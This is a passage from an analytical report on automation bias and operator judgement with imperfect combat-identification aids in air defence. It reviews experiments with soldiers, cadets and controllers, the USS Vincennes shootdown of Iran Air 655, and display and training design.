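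The comparison does not show which approach is safer. The Army and Navy faced different threats in different airspace, and accident counts mean little without the number of contacts each system handled. In 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy fighter, which is another reason not to treat the Navy's approach as a proven remedy.

### When a sensor fault should change the mode

A sensor fault that shortens detection range leaves the crew less time to respond, which favours automatic fire. But the same fault can make the system's classifications less reliable, which favours human judgement. A crew that always switched to manual control after a fault could be overwhelmed by a missile raid, and one that switched to automatic fire whenever time was short would shoot down more friendly aircraft.

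Hawley and colleagues call switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode "trading" control. The choice of mode should take into account how reliable the automation is, what happens if it fails, and how it affects operators' workload, awareness, trust and skills. They set no thresholds for these factors, but the time budget and the 2003 shootdowns suggest some triggers.

| Trigger | Change of mode |
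|---|---|
| The time for judgement falls below the time a check takes | Stop counting on approval as a safeguard, and decide which kinds of track the system may engage without a check |
| The IFF interrogator fails or lacks codes | Stop automatic fire at any kind of track whose label depends on IFF silence |
| Interference starts to create false tracks | Require a second sensor to confirm a track before automatic fire |
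| The unit loses its data links | Require approval for any track that could be a friendly aircraft |
| A raid ends or friendly aircraft return | Go back from veto to approval |

Commanders can calculate the first trigger before an attack. In the invented example, a check takes 20 seconds, so the crew needs 75 seconds from detection to impact. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 22.5 kilometres in that time. If the radar can no longer detect such missiles at that distance, the crew will not have time for a proper check before approving fire. Commanders could move another radar forward, have a neighbouring unit share its tracks, or authorise automatic fire for a narrow class of targets.

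That class should depend on evidence that the fault has not affected. When IFF is down, a steep, very fast ballistic path can still distinguish a missile from an aircraft, unless a descending Tornado would also fit the profile. If no such evidence remains, the crew has to choose between firing at tracks it can't identify and letting some attackers through. A commander should make that choice beforehand, based on the likely mix of missiles and friendly aircraft, because the crew can't work it out in 5 seconds.

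Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which adjusting the division of work between operator and machine during a task produced better results than keeping it fixed. But people who have been monitoring an automatic system are slow to take over, so a switch to manual control during a raid may come at the worst time. Frequent switching would also add confusion. To limit it when the radar's range hovers around 22.5 kilometres, the crew could stop relying on approval below that distance and return to it only once the range is back above, say, 26 kilometres.

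Everyone who can give a firing order also needs to know the current mode. In the F/A-18 case, an order to prepare the launchers amounted to permission to fire because the batteries were in automatic mode. Preparing a launcher and authorising it to fire should therefore be separate commands in every mode. A headquarters that has lost contact with a battery should not assume that the battery has received a change of mode until the battery confirms the new setting.

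## How well operators judge with imperfect aids

Having time to check a label helps a crew protect friendly aircraft only if the crew can tell when the label is wrong. Experiments can measure how often people manage this by comparing their accuracy with no aid, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Following wrong advice is one form of automation bias, and rejecting correct advice is underuse. The first rate should be calculated as a share of the cases where the aid is wrong, and the second as a share of those where it is right.

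Most experiments gave people a clear view and varied only the aid. A crew with a damaged radar has a poor view and often a poor aid, so the few experiments that also worsened the view are the most relevant.

### Soldiers with a darkened view

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (Kogler, 2003) tested twelve US military police soldiers on a live-fire range. Targets popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. In each run, ten targets wore a tiger-stripe pattern that marked them as threats and five wore US Army camouflage. The soldiers had orders to shoot every threat on sight and avoid shooting friends. They wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light, and the darkest pair made conditions close to dusk.

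Without an aid, the soldiers shot 20 of 60 friendly targets through the clear goggles, 22 through the middle ones and 41 through the darkest. They failed to engage 12 of 120 threats through the clear goggles and 17 through the darkest. With the results for all twelve soldiers pooled, their sensitivity in telling friend from threat (d′) fell from about 1.7 with the clear goggles to 0.6 with the darkest. They still shot at most of the threats, so nearly all of the lost sensitivity showed up as friendly fire. Individual soldiers differed greatly. Over three unaided runs, one shot 14 of 15 friendly targets and another shot one.

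In other runs the soldiers could press a switch on the rifle to query a target, and a voice in the headset answered "friend" or "unknown". This imitated an infantry version of IFF that queries soldiers by laser. The perfect version recognised all five friends, while the faulty version recognised three and answered "unknown" for the other two. Neither version called a threat a friend. Kogler told the soldiers before each run which version they had.

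With the perfect aid, soldiers shot no friends in 180 chances. The table shows the results with the faulty aid. Its last column gives the result expected if soldiers never shot a friend the aid identified and judged the rest as well as they did without the aid.

| Light through the goggles | Friends shot, no aid (of 60) | Friends shot, faulty aid (of 60) | Expected with faulty aid |
|---|---|---|---|
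| 75% | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 9 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 16 |

The observed numbers are close to the expected ones. Kogler's tables do not show which friends the soldiers shot, but no soldier with the faulty aid shot more than two friends in a run, and the aid failed to recognise two in each run. If all the friends shot were ones the aid had failed to recognise, the soldiers shot 38 of 72 such friends, or 53 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of friends when they had no aid. The "unknown" reply may have made the soldiers slightly more willing to fire, but twelve soldiers are too few to establish a difference of 7 percentage points.

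Kogler read the results less favourably to the soldiers, concluding that their reliance on a faulty aid increased friendly fire. In a questionnaire after each run, the soldiers reported relying more on the aid as the goggles got darker. With the faulty aid, they estimated that they based 60 per cent of their decision on their own eyes through the clear goggles and 23 per cent through the darkest. Friendly fire nearly doubled, from 9 to 17, but it also doubled when the soldiers had no aid, so the darkness alone can explain most of the rise.

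Shooting at an "unknown" target was also reasonable on this range, because with the faulty aid, ten of the twelve targets that produced "unknown" in each run were threats, or 83 per cent. If only one target in ten had been a threat, an "unknown" target would have had a 22 per cent chance of being one. A soldier who kept shooting at "unknown" targets on a street with mostly friendly troops would shoot far more friendly troops than on the range.

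The aid did not slow the soldiers down. A query took 1.9 seconds on average, but they fired their first shot at a threat after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 seconds without one. The query apparently replaced time they would otherwise have spent looking. They also did not miss significantly more threats with an aid.

*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) tested an aid that highlighted targets without identifying them as friendly or hostile. Twenty-eight soldiers searched a virtual environment for simulated people, by day and by night, and identified those they found. The aid highlighted some of the targets. One version was more likely to highlight hostile targets, another was more likely to highlight friendly ones, and a third had no such bias.

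The detector helped the soldiers find targets, especially at night. The soldiers were also better at distinguishing hostile from friendly targets when the targets were highlighted. They adjusted their response criterion to the detector's bias, but not enough, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta".

An invented example shows how much a highlight should change a soldier's judgement. Suppose hostile and friendly targets are equally common, and the detector highlights 80 per cent of the hostile ones and 40 per cent of the friendly ones. Two-thirds of highlighted targets are then hostile, compared with a quarter of those not highlighted. A soldier who considers both mistakes equally bad should call a highlighted target friendly only if its appearance favours "friendly" by more than two to one. A soldier who adjusts too little might do so at 1.5 to one, and would miss some hostile targets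 that the highlight could have helped identify.

This reluctance makes soldiers less accurate as long as the detector's bias stays the same. If a sensor fault changes the bias, it limits their errors, because soldiers who had fully adjusted to the old bias would now be wrong more often. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling operators about a known bias. That would help when the bias is stable, but a crew whose sensor has just failed may not know the new bias.

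### Aids with different error rates

*Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment in which 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Some worked alone, while others had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. The rate of misuse, or relying on the aid too much, was 27 per cent, and the rate of disuse, or relying on it too little, was 13 per cent. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability. According to Kogler, the students did not seem especially sensitive to how reliable the aid was.

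Whether automation bias was the bigger problem depends on how often the aid is wrong. The table gives the errors per 100 slides, assuming that students made an error on 27 per cent of the slides where the aid was wrong and on 13 per cent of those where it was right, whatever the aid's reliability.

| Aid is right | Errors when the aid was wrong | Errors when the aid was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
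| 90% of the time | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| 75% of the time | 6.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| 60% of the time | 10.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 |

With the best aid, failing to use correct advice would cause more than four times as many errors as following wrong advice. Teaching these students only to distrust the aid would therefore address the smaller group of errors. In air defence, one kind of error may do more harm than the other, so a crew would still have to weigh them by their consequences.

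A more reliable aid can also make people worse at catching its mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The more reliable aid can still lead to fewer errors overall. For example, if an aid is wrong once in 100 cases and people follow it 60 per cent of the times it is wrong, they make 0.6 errors per 100 cases. If it is wrong ten times in 100 and they follow it 30 per cent of those times, they make three.

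The form of the advice also matters. In Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's command-and-control experiment with 18 participants, when the aid was usually right, its errors reduced accuracy more if it made recommendations than if it only organised information. When the aid was less reliable, errors in organising information also reduced accuracy.

Imperfect aids can impair experienced operators too. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) tested air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. With a reliable aid, the controllers found conflicts sooner and more accurately than they did without one. With an imperfect aid, their performance fell significantly. They were more confident working without the aid when it was imperfect, but their trust ratings did not differ between the reliable and imperfect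 aids. A unit that surveys its operators' trust could therefore miss a change in how well they work with the system.

Studies disagree on whether false alarms or misses harm operators' performance more. The controllers tended to do worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that gave false alarms, but the difference was marginal. In a 2007 experiment, Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms did more damage to performance on the task the aid supported. Frequent false alarms make people slow to respond to alerts, while frequent misses make them watch the raw data more closely, at the expense of their other tasks. A degraded sensor can cause both kinds of error, and an air-defence operator usually has other tasks that could suffer.

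### Radar cues that raised confidence but not accuracy

In the experiments above, the researchers decided when the aid would fail. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), instead used the output of real detection software. Twelve volunteers from a US Air Force base viewed radar images of the ground, collected with a modified fighter radar. Each image contained a Scud missile launcher, a truck that looked similar and a communications van. The volunteers had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier studies with such images.

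The software drew boxes around the four most likely spots in each image. In a third of the 180 images, all four boxes marked background. In another third, they marked the launcher, the truck and two patches of background, and in the final third, they marked all three vehicles and one patch of background. The volunteers saw every image once with the boxes and once without, and could ignore the boxes or switch them off.

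Across all the images, the operators found the launcher 79 per cent of the time both with and without the boxes, but the boxes raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4. In the most cluttered scenes, accuracy was 63 per cent without the boxes and 62 per cent with them, while confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8. With the boxes, these operators would have given a commander more confident answers that were no more likely to be right. The comparison is solid because the same people judged the same images both ways.

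In an unplanned analysis, See and colleagues then split the results by what the boxes marked. The table shows the percentage of launchers found.

| Boxes | Open ground | Along a treeline | Scattered trees | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| Background only | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

The researchers concluded that a set of entirely false cues is worse than no aid. Such cues also slowed people down in the scenes with scattered trees, where they took an average of 14.5 seconds to find the launcher, compared with 8.6 seconds without cue boxes.

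The conclusion may be right, but the comparison behind it is weak. The researchers compared each set of 60 images with the unaided average for all 180. Software is more likely to miss a launcher that gives a faint echo, and people would also find it hard to see. The 60 images with false boxes may therefore have been harder. The results for open ground suggest that the sets differed. Accuracy there was 100 per cent when every box was false and 86 per cent when one marked the launcher. Wrong boxes are unlikely to have helped, although a box around the similar truck might have misled some people.

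The boxes might have had no effect on accuracy. If they did nothing and the three sets simply differed in difficulty, the results would still vary from row to row, and both overall figures would still be 79. Comparing the same 60 images with and without their false boxes would settle the question. The gap between false boxes and no boxes was also statistically significant only when the researchers measured the percentage found, not when they measured sensitivity.

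Older experiments that See and colleagues review support the more limited claim that too many false cues cancel the benefit of correct ones. In a 1986 radar study by Jauer and others, people working unaided designated the target correctly with a probability of 0.67. The probability was the same with software that gave three false alarms per image, but rose to 0.90 with one false alarm and 0.93 with none. In Fulkerson's 1980 study, one cue always marked the true target, and one, four or eight others were false. People did significantly better with cues than without them only when there was one false cue.

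If a fault raised the number of false alarms from one to three per image, an aid like Jauer's would lose all its benefit, even if it still found every target it found before. A crew that judged the aid only by the targets it missed would not notice the loss.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In the most recent of these experiments, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from an earlier study by two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn. That study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little tend to be overconfident.

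Both groups learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice trials with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After each answer, they usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

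In one study, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The researchers concluded that cadets are less prone to automation bias but equally prone to underusing AI advice.

#### What the percentages divide by

The analysis seems to include all AI advice, right or wrong, whether or not it agreed with the participant's first answer, although the paper describes it as covering advice that contradicted that answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy trials with AI advice of any kind, which is close to the 516 in the analysis.

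| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the wrong answer after wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of wrong-advice trials (statistical model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The model in the fourth row used only trials with wrong advice, which is the appropriate denominator. Its estimates are about twice the headline figures, as expected if half the advice was wrong. Cadets still did better than civilians, but they followed wrong advice about once in 12 times (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 per cent), rather than the once in 25 given by the headline figure.

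The figures for underuse have a more serious problem because they probably include cadets who were right the first time, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials would have had correct advice. If all 229 counted cases were rejections, cadets would have rejected 89 per cent of that advice, which is much less likely. In practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 199 of the 229 would be cases of agreement, and only about 30 would be cadets who kept a wrong answer after hearing the right one.

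There is therefore little support for the finding that people rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. There is also little support for the finding that cadets and civilians were equally prone to underuse, because the number of agreements depends on how often each group was right to begin with.

#### Who was compared with whom

The civilians averaged 52 per cent in the practice trials, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though they had no time limit and a clear view. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by following an adviser, so calling this a bias seems harsh. The difference between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But five practice trials measure skill only roughly, so some of the difference could still come from the cadets being better at the task.

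The surveys were also three years apart, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from the spread of AI tools since 2022. The cadets were also all at one American academy and 72 per cent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey. American students tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison group.

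For these reasons the study cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference, as the researchers acknowledge. In their model, neither participants' AI background nor their opinions of AI were significantly related to how often they followed wrong advice, which gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI explains the difference.

Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the descriptions of testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the descriptions carried no information, since the advice was wrong equally often under either one. A description of an aid's testing can also become uninformative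 in service, because "extensively tested" usually means tested with working sensors. A crew that hears it may keep following the aid after a fault has made those tests irrelevant.

#### The trials that were left out

The main analysis covers only the five easier trials. In the five harder ones, one of the three identifying features could be completely hidden, so participants could not always work out the answer from the picture. Kahn and colleagues excluded these trials because participants cannot be blamed for following advice they are unable to check. This is a sensible way to isolate automation bias, but it removes the trials that most resemble degraded sensing.

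Hiding a feature also changes how a participant should respond to advice. Suppose the visible features leave a 60 per cent chance that an aircraft is friendly, and an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time says it is an enemy. If the adviser's errors are unrelated to what the participant can see, the odds that the aircraft is an enemy are 40 to 60 multiplied by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 160 to 60. That is a 73 per cent chance, so the participant should change the answer from friendly to enemy. If the adviser is right only half the time, as in this experiment, the chance stays at 40 per cent. The trials with hidden features could have shown whether cadets adjust to the adviser's accuracy, at least when they know it.

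The experiment also did not test automation bias by omission, where a person does nothing because the aid gave no alert. At Port Shuaiba, the sensors missed the drone and no alarm sounded. The aid in the experiment always gave advice, so the results cannot show how often people would notice such a threat by themselves.

#### Earlier studies of soldiers

Two older studies of soldiers make it hard to accept Kahn and colleagues' description of their results as "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". In 2002, Kogler gave serving soldiers an aid that failed to recognise some friendly targets, counted how many they shot and linked the result to research on the misuse of automation. Reiner and colleagues measured how a biased detector changed the judgements of 28 soldiers. Both studies tested people already in the forces, while Kahn and colleagues' West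 Point participants were still training to be officers.

The West Point study measures the effect of advice more directly than Kogler's data do. Its participants answered before they received the advice, so the study shows each change from right to wrong. With Kogler's data, the effect of the aid has to be estimated by comparing runs. The West Point study also has about 20 times as many military participants. It would be fairer to call the study the largest of these experiments to record military participants' answers both before and after wrong advice.

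### A worse view and a worse aid together

Kogler's experiment is one of the few that varied both the clarity of the view and the reliability of the aid. Another is a 1991 study by Adams, which See and colleagues describe. People identified seven types of ship in infrared images at three levels of distortion, with and without a recogniser that was right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. The recogniser improved their accuracy at every combination of distortion and reliability, and it helped most when the image was badly distorted and the recogniser was right 90 per cent of the time.

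Accuracy figures from studies with different numbers of choices are not comparable. A recogniser that is right 60 per cent of the time is much better than guessing among seven ship types, which would be right 14 per cent of the time, but only slightly better than guessing between two answers, such as "friendly" and "enemy", which would be right 50 per cent of the time. In a related ship study by Kibbe and Weisgerber, also from 1991, a recogniser that was right half the time did not significantly improve people's accuracy, while versions that were right 70 and 90 per cent of the time did.

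These results suggest that an aid with known faults can be most valuable when people can hardly see. Among Kogler's soldiers, the faulty aid was associated with 24 fewer friends shot out of 60 in the dark, compared with 11 fewer through the clear goggles. The difference from having no aid was statistically significant only in the dark.

This holds only if the aid keeps working as the view worsens. In Kogler's experiment, the goggles darkened the soldiers' view but didn't affect the aid, which failed for the same number of friends at every light level. Real degradation can affect both the view and the aid. Smoke can hide a soldier and block a laser query, and a damaged radar gives the same poor data to the recogniser and the person checking it.

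How much an aid helps can depend on whether it fails for the same friends that soldiers misidentify by eye. In Kogler's study, unaided soldiers with clear goggles shot 20 of 60 friends, and the faulty aid failed to recognise 24 of 60. Because the two kinds of failure were unrelated, soldiers with the aid shot only 9 friends. If the aid had still recognised three friends in five but had failed for every friend the soldiers could not recognise by eye, the soldiers could have shot all 20, and the aid would have prevented none of the shootings.

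Crews need evidence about this second case, and none of these experiments was designed to provide it. The study by See and colleagues comes closest, because its software and volunteers worked from the same radar data. But for each kind of terrain, it used equal numbers of images with correct boxes and images with entirely false ones, so its results cannot show whether the software and the volunteers did badly on the same scenes. A direct test would add one simulated fault to the sensor data and give the damaged data to both the recogniser and the operator. It would then measure how often both were wrong about the same contact, which cannot be worked out from their separate accuracy rates.

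### From test participants to combat crews

None of the participants were air-defence crew members working at their own consoles. Most of the evidence on aid reliability comes from students. The soldiers and cadets were young and had little or no experience of the job, and the controllers were professionals in a different field.

The order in which people see the evidence probably matters more than who they are. The West Point cadets answered before they saw the advice, and people are often reluctant to change an answer they have given. On an air-defence display, the label may already be there when the operator first looks at a track. In the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students saw the aid's diagnosis first. After a long run of correct diagnoses, 18 of 42 students (43 per cent) followed a wrong one, compared with 8 per cent of the West Point trials with wrong advice.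 The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the West Point figure is probably too low for an operator who sees the label first.

The experiments were also short and constantly busy. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and Kogler scheduled five minutes for each run. Two-thirds of Kogler's targets were threats, whereas a Patriot operator may watch friendly traffic for weeks before a real missile appears. Experiments this short cannot measure how well a person catches an error after weeks without one.

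Working in a crew could improve or worsen an operator's judgement. A second operator with another sensor may catch a mistake that the first one missed, but one who reads the same label from the same screen adds confidence and little evidence. Rank and procedure also matter. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders tell people to trust an aid more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's psychology. They suggest studying this through experiments with teams. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to trust the system, so even a crew with the cadets' low rate of automation bias might have fired.

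Fear could also give operators a strong reason to accept a "hostile" label, if they believe a missile is coming, or a reason to doubt it, if they have just heard about a friendly-fire incident. Kogler used live ammunition and explained the consequences of each mistake, but the soldiers were not under fire.

Even in tests with real crews, the mistakes operators make by trusting a good aid would be hard to study, because the aid is seldom wrong. If an aid mislabels one track in 1,000 and operators follow the wrong label 8 per cent of the time, researchers would have to watch about 250,000 tracks to see 20 such mistakes, the number in the West Point study. They would therefore have to insert errors on purpose, and operators who meet many inserted errors may become more suspicious than they would be on duty. For this reason, comparisons between conditions, such as light and dark or a working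 and a faulty aid, are more likely to carry over to combat than any single error rate. A planner who needs the rate for a particular crew has to measure it on that crew's equipment, with faults rare enough that the crew does not expect them.

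## Designing displays and training for unreliable aids

An operator can reject a wrong label only if the evidence against it is visible and the operator looks at it. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis was working properly, and the ship's computers held data that contradicted what the crew believed, so the case shows how correct sensor data can fail to inform a crew's decision.

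### What the Vincennes's computers recorded

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The missile hit about seven minutes after radar first detected the airliner. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

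| | Data tapes | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Height | Climbing: 11,230 feet at 16 nautical miles, 12,950 at 10 | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Aircraft type | None | F-14 |

The IFF error probably came from a control that did not follow the target. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the airport and queried it from a separate IFF panel. The panel accepted replies only from a chosen area, which the operator had to move by hand. That area stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The investigators think a military aircraft on the ground answered and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its reply to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and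 another crew member tagged the track "F-14". The main computer never linked a Mode II reply to the airliner.

The tag then appeared on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers shared. They showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, an officer had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller console display. The captain's air-warfare adviser had such a display in front of him but relied on a petty officer who was calling out over the internal voice network that the aircraft was descending. The adviser testified that he "had no reason to doubt" such reports.

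Three other people believed the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached this conclusion independently. One mistake on a shared voice network can lead four people to report a descent.

The investigators never established why the petty officer reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit. The investigators also thought he might have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners might have mistaken it for the height. The figure of 7,800 feet matches the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit, so some crew members may have remembered a number from after the launch as coming from before it.

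According to a later account quoted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the confusion arose from a reused track number. The ship first tracked the airliner as 4474 and then as 4131. In this account, Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474 and received the details of a US Navy jet descending at 450 knots. The tapes partly support this. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected a track numbered 4474 that was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew attributed to the airliner. But the published timeline records no such question from Rogers, and the investigators ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link. If the account is right, showing height on the large screens and barring the reuse of a number within minutes would both have helped.

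### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Some accounts claim that the system identified the aircraft correctly and the crew ignored it. EBSCO, a reference publisher, writes that the IFF "reported the target as a commercial airliner", and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also write in their 2024 study that the system identified a civilian aircraft. MiGFlug's *The Iran Air 655 Tragedy* makes the narrower claim that Aegis correctly identified a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code.

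The investigation supports the claim that the aircraft was climbing, but not the claim that Aegis identified it. An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", and the ship's radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could recognise an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgement. The Mode III reply did not settle the question either, because military aircraft also use that mode, as Snopes points out. The investigation's own glossary describes Mode III as "civilian aircraft", which may have encouraged the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft.

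Some crew members came closer than the software to identifying the contact correctly. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, crew members judged it to be a civilian flight. They say they told an officer, who did not recall hearing it. On the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

Correct height data would have been useful evidence, but not proof. Suppose that 95 per cent of airliners leaving the airport climb steadily towards the ship and 5 per cent descend, while half of attackers climb and half descend. If the contact was equally likely to be an airliner or an attacker, a reported climb lowers the chance of an attack from 50 to 34 per cent, and a reported descent raises it to 91 per cent. The false report of a descent therefore makes a large difference to an undecided captain. But if other evidence,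 such as an F-14 tag, has already convinced him that an attack is 95 per cent likely, a correctly reported climb lowers this only to 91 per cent.

The three senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed on this point. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the matter, because Rogers heard the first such report only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also thought Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified contact the same way as an F-14. If Crowe is right, a better height display alone would probably not have saved the airliner.

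The investigators recommended letting crews show altitude on the large screens. This could clutter the screens unless crews can limit it to the tracks that matter. They also recommended making the IFF panel's query area follow the selected track, which removes a manual step. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending" and putting vital data together so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also wanted a senior air-warfare officer to confirm any report that changed the picture just before firing. On the Vincennes, this would have taken one look at a console. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators.

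### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Navy followed the investigation with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, the officer who directs the fight. For a selected track, the display listed the evidence for and against each explanation, such as an attack or a lost airliner, and the assumptions needed to explain away the evidence against it. It also plotted the track's history, so the officers could see a climb or descent without remembering earlier altitudes.

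Pairs of experienced officers ran simulator scenarios with and without the prototype. With it, they were aware of more of the critical contacts and took more of the defensive actions the scenarios called for. These results support putting contrary evidence next to the label, but they do not show that such a display corrects bad inputs. On the Vincennes, it would have listed the stray Mode II reply as evidence for an F-14, unless it also showed that the reply came from the airport.

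The programme also studied training. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that more than ten years of Navy research led to the conclusions that Aegis operators need practice in adapting to unfamiliar situations and that crews need training as teams as well as individuals. The Vincennes illustrates the need for team training. Rogers had moved most of the responsibility for air warfare to his adviser, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check. The petty officer then informally took the lead, and his superiors accepted his reports.

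### Telling people how reliable an aid is

A simpler display gives the operator a figure for the aid's reliability. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, with a simulation of the rifle-mounted aid that Kogler's soldiers used. The aid classified targets as "friend" or "unknown". They told some participants how reliable it was and left others to judge this from experience.

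The study measured reliance through the response criterion, which reflects how willing participants were to shoot. This is better than counting how often people agree with the aid, because a person may reach the same answer independently by looking at the target. If people use an "unknown" reply properly, they should become more willing to shoot when most unknown targets are hostile, and less willing when many are friends. Participants who knew the aid's reliability relied on it more appropriately than those who did not.

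In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested displays that showed reliability information during the task. They compared a pie chart with a mesh pattern, and tested whether to combine the reliability information with the identity or show it separately. Showing reliability during the task suits equipment whose reliability changes, because a figure given in a briefing cannot change with it. But it also gives the soldier more to read in the few seconds before shooting.

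People do not necessarily check whether they should trust such information. The West Point cadets changed their answers more often for an adviser described as extensively tested, although it was no more accurate than the other adviser.

A correct long-run figure can also do harm after a fault. In an invented example, a soldier faces 50 hostile and 50 friendly targets. The aid recognises 40 of the friends and answers "unknown" for everyone else, so 50 of the 60 unknown targets (83 per cent) are hostile. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, the soldier should shoot an unknown target unless its appearance favours "friend" by more than five to one.

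Jamming then cuts the number of friends the aid can recognise to 10. The other 40 are now among 90 unknown targets, and only 56 per cent of those are hostile. The soldier should hold fire when the appearance favours "friend" by more than 1.25 to one. The table shows the result for a soldier whose eyesight alone gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.

| Figure the soldier uses during jamming | Friends shot (of 50) | Hostile targets missed (of 50) |
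|---|---|---|
| Old figure, 83% hostile | 35 | 1 |
| Current figure, 56% hostile | 16 | 12 |

A soldier who follows the old figure exactly shoots more than twice as many friendly troops as one who follows the current figure. Following the current figure reduces total mistakes from 36 to 28, but the soldier lets 11 more hostile targets through, because the figure cannot restore the recognition lost to jamming.

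### Showing the state of the evidence

Engineers could avoid this problem by calculating a new reliability figure for each fault, but they rarely know the error rate under a fault that has just appeared. Even without that figure, a display can show the evidence for the label. The table sketches such a display for Flight 655 at 16 nautical miles, using the investigation's data.

| Part of the display | Content |
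|---|---|
| Label and its source | "F-14", entered by the crew about three minutes ago; the computer proposes no type |
| Height | 11,230 feet and climbing since take-off; current |
| IFF | Mode III, current, used by civilian and military aircraft; one Mode II reply, about three minutes old, from the airport area and not linked to this track |
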